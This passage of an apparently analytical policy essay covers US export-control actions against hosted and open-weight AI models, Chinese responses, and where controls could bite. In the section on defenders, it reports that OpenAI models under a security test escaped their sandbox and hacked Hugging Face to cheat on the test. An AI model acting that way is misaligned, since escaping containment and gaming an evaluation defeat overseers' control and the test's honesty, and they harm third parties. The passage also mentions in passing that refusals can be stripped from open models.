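In the letter, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The regulation was an odd choice, as Harvard Law Review points out, because it concerns users from a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order covered nearly everyone without US citizenship or permanent residence. Commerce didn't identify any military-intelligence use of the two models in the letter.

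The bigger dispute is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights probably receives the technology, while an ordinary user only sends a prompt and gets an answer.

According to the Harvard Law Review, a model's answer probably doesn't count as a release of the model. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but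 distillation resembles the reconstruction that the rules already allow.

Rozenshtein describes another possible basis for the order. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might itself count as technology. This theory would connect the control to the harm but would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking a foreign customer's request for a recipe. The letter named the models rather than particular answers.

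In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the existing rules didn't cover such use. A company challenged the June order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the order within ten days.

Anthropic might also have argued that its models were widely available and so fell under the exception for published material. That argument fits poorly with the other one, because it is hard to claim that Anthropic has published a model if users never receive it.

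### The proposals to restrict open weights

In July 2026, a month after the June order, attention turned to models that no company can switch off. Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". American exporters usually need a licence to supply companies on that list. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing was also considering export restrictions, including on new open-weight models.

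The American threats, made days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, didn't stop Moonshot from releasing them. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would limit what American companies could send it, but wouldn't by itself stop anyone from downloading its models. Better protection against distillation might not have prevented Kimi K3 either. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that distillation couldn't explain away the model's performance, even though his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

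*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that by September the American options also included an order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Industry companies had signed a letter opposing broad limits. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes subjecting Chinese models to the same mandatory safety tests as any others. This fits the risk better than judging models by nationality, since people can remove refusals from American open models just as they can from Chinese ones.

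Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that, by 15 October, the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower response, consisting of technical defences, bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

China's position was also unsettled. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, but also for security and control. In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that the government hadn't yet decided how to balance them. Chinese companies have a commercial reason to keep publishing model weights, because it helps them win users abroad. But Uren doubts that Beijing will tolerate increasingly dangerous models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

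### Can anyone supervise a released model?

The first argument for restricting open weights is that nobody can recall them. For example, archives kept many of the models that Civitai deleted. A government that changes its mind after a release can punish the developer but can't retrieve the copies.

Some uses of models that anyone can modify can still be supervised. At the compression that lets gpt-oss run on one chip, the much larger Inkling would need roughly eight. Many people who want to use a model of that size will rent the chips or pay a company to run it, and the company providing either service can check its customers and watch for abuse. But anyone with a good home computer can run a small model without such a company, and small models are enough to copy a face or sort political posts.

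The permanence of a release is a reason to require stronger evidence beforehand, but it doesn't show that a particular release does more harm than good.

### Does restriction push people to worse alternatives?

Opponents of restrictions argue that users will switch to models with less supervision. Their argument is most convincing when only one country acts. If the United States stopped its developers from publishing capable models, people could still download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and Washington would have even less influence over how the developers of those models test them for safety. An article in Lawfare argues that denying people American models has sped up the rise of Chinese ones, citing traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. But Chinese models are also cheaper, so the traffic can't show how much of their growth came from denying people American ones.

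The objection would be weaker if China restricted its developers too. Even then, earlier models would stay available, so a joint restriction would limit only improvements. It could still give people time to fix flaws in their software, as vetted access does. Some casual users would also give up instead of switching, as they probably did after Civitai's bans.

### Who gains power?

Restricting weights would leave the most capable models with a few companies that can charge for them, change them or cut customers off, which gives those companies an interest in restriction. Uren cites an Axios report in which a source close to the administration said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. A regulator should therefore be careful about relying on these companies' account of the danger, though their interest doesn't make it false.

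The June order shows how concentration can affect users. A single letter to one company made two models unavailable worldwide. A hospital running a downloaded model on its own machines would not have been affected.

However, publishing weights spreads power less than it seems to. Thousands of people can adapt the model, but few of them could afford to train its successor. Sharma argues that Chinese developers give their weights away to sell related products and services, and that users therefore still come to depend on the supplier.

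### Do defenders need open models?

The best case for this claim comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a security test escaped their closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, so no sensitive data had to leave the company, and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

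Defenders sometimes need a model that will handle attack code, and they may need it immediately. Vetted access could solve the problem of refusals for companies that signed up before being attacked, but it wouldn't help those that hadn't, or those that can't send their data to a provider. Hugging Face could have kept its copy of GLM-5.2 under a ban on future releases. But the harm to defenders from such a ban would grow over time, as attackers got better models and the downloadable ones fell behind.

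An article on software exports in Just Security makes a more practical objection. Export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check every customer. They would also do little about misuse at home, because someone in the United States who downloads an American company's model isn't exporting anything.

### Where a control could still work

Khawam argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (September 2026) that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is useful if the technology has to pass through it and someone there can block it. The stages between training a model and using it vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

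| Stage | What a government could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | Make large new models harder to build | Fine-tuning on a home computer |
| Publication of weights | Require tests or a licence first | Foreign developers and models already released |
| Hosted access | Make the provider check customers | Anyone with a downloaded copy |
| Hosting sites and rented chips | Make them remove models or check users | Private copies and small models |
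| Sale of a specialised model | Require a licence for certain buyers or uses | Free releases and buyers who lie |

The US government is putting most of its effort into chips. On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users. Exporters also face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

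This could slow the development of the next large Chinese model and of the specialised models that people would make from it. It would not affect adapters for models that are already public. An August 2026 article in Just Security similarly argues that export controls still impose real costs in chipmaking equipment, but can't determine who leads in AI when open releases and fine-tuning spread the work across every continent.

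Requiring a licence to publish weights would give a government a last chance to prevent a release, but in the United States it might conflict with free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The government could argue from the encryption rules, which control encryption software for what it does, not for any information it conveys, and therefore treat it differently from other software. Weights are similar in that hardly anyone reads them, but researchers do study them to learn how models work.

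Export controls on the artillery adapter are most likely to work at the point of sale. The company keeps the file private, can identify the customer and has a good idea of what the customer wants, so it can apply for a licence, and a government can punish it if it doesn't. The same is true if the company sends engineers to fine-tune a model on a foreign army's own computers. But an army that downloads the base model and trains the adapter itself needs nothing from the company, so there is no sale to control.
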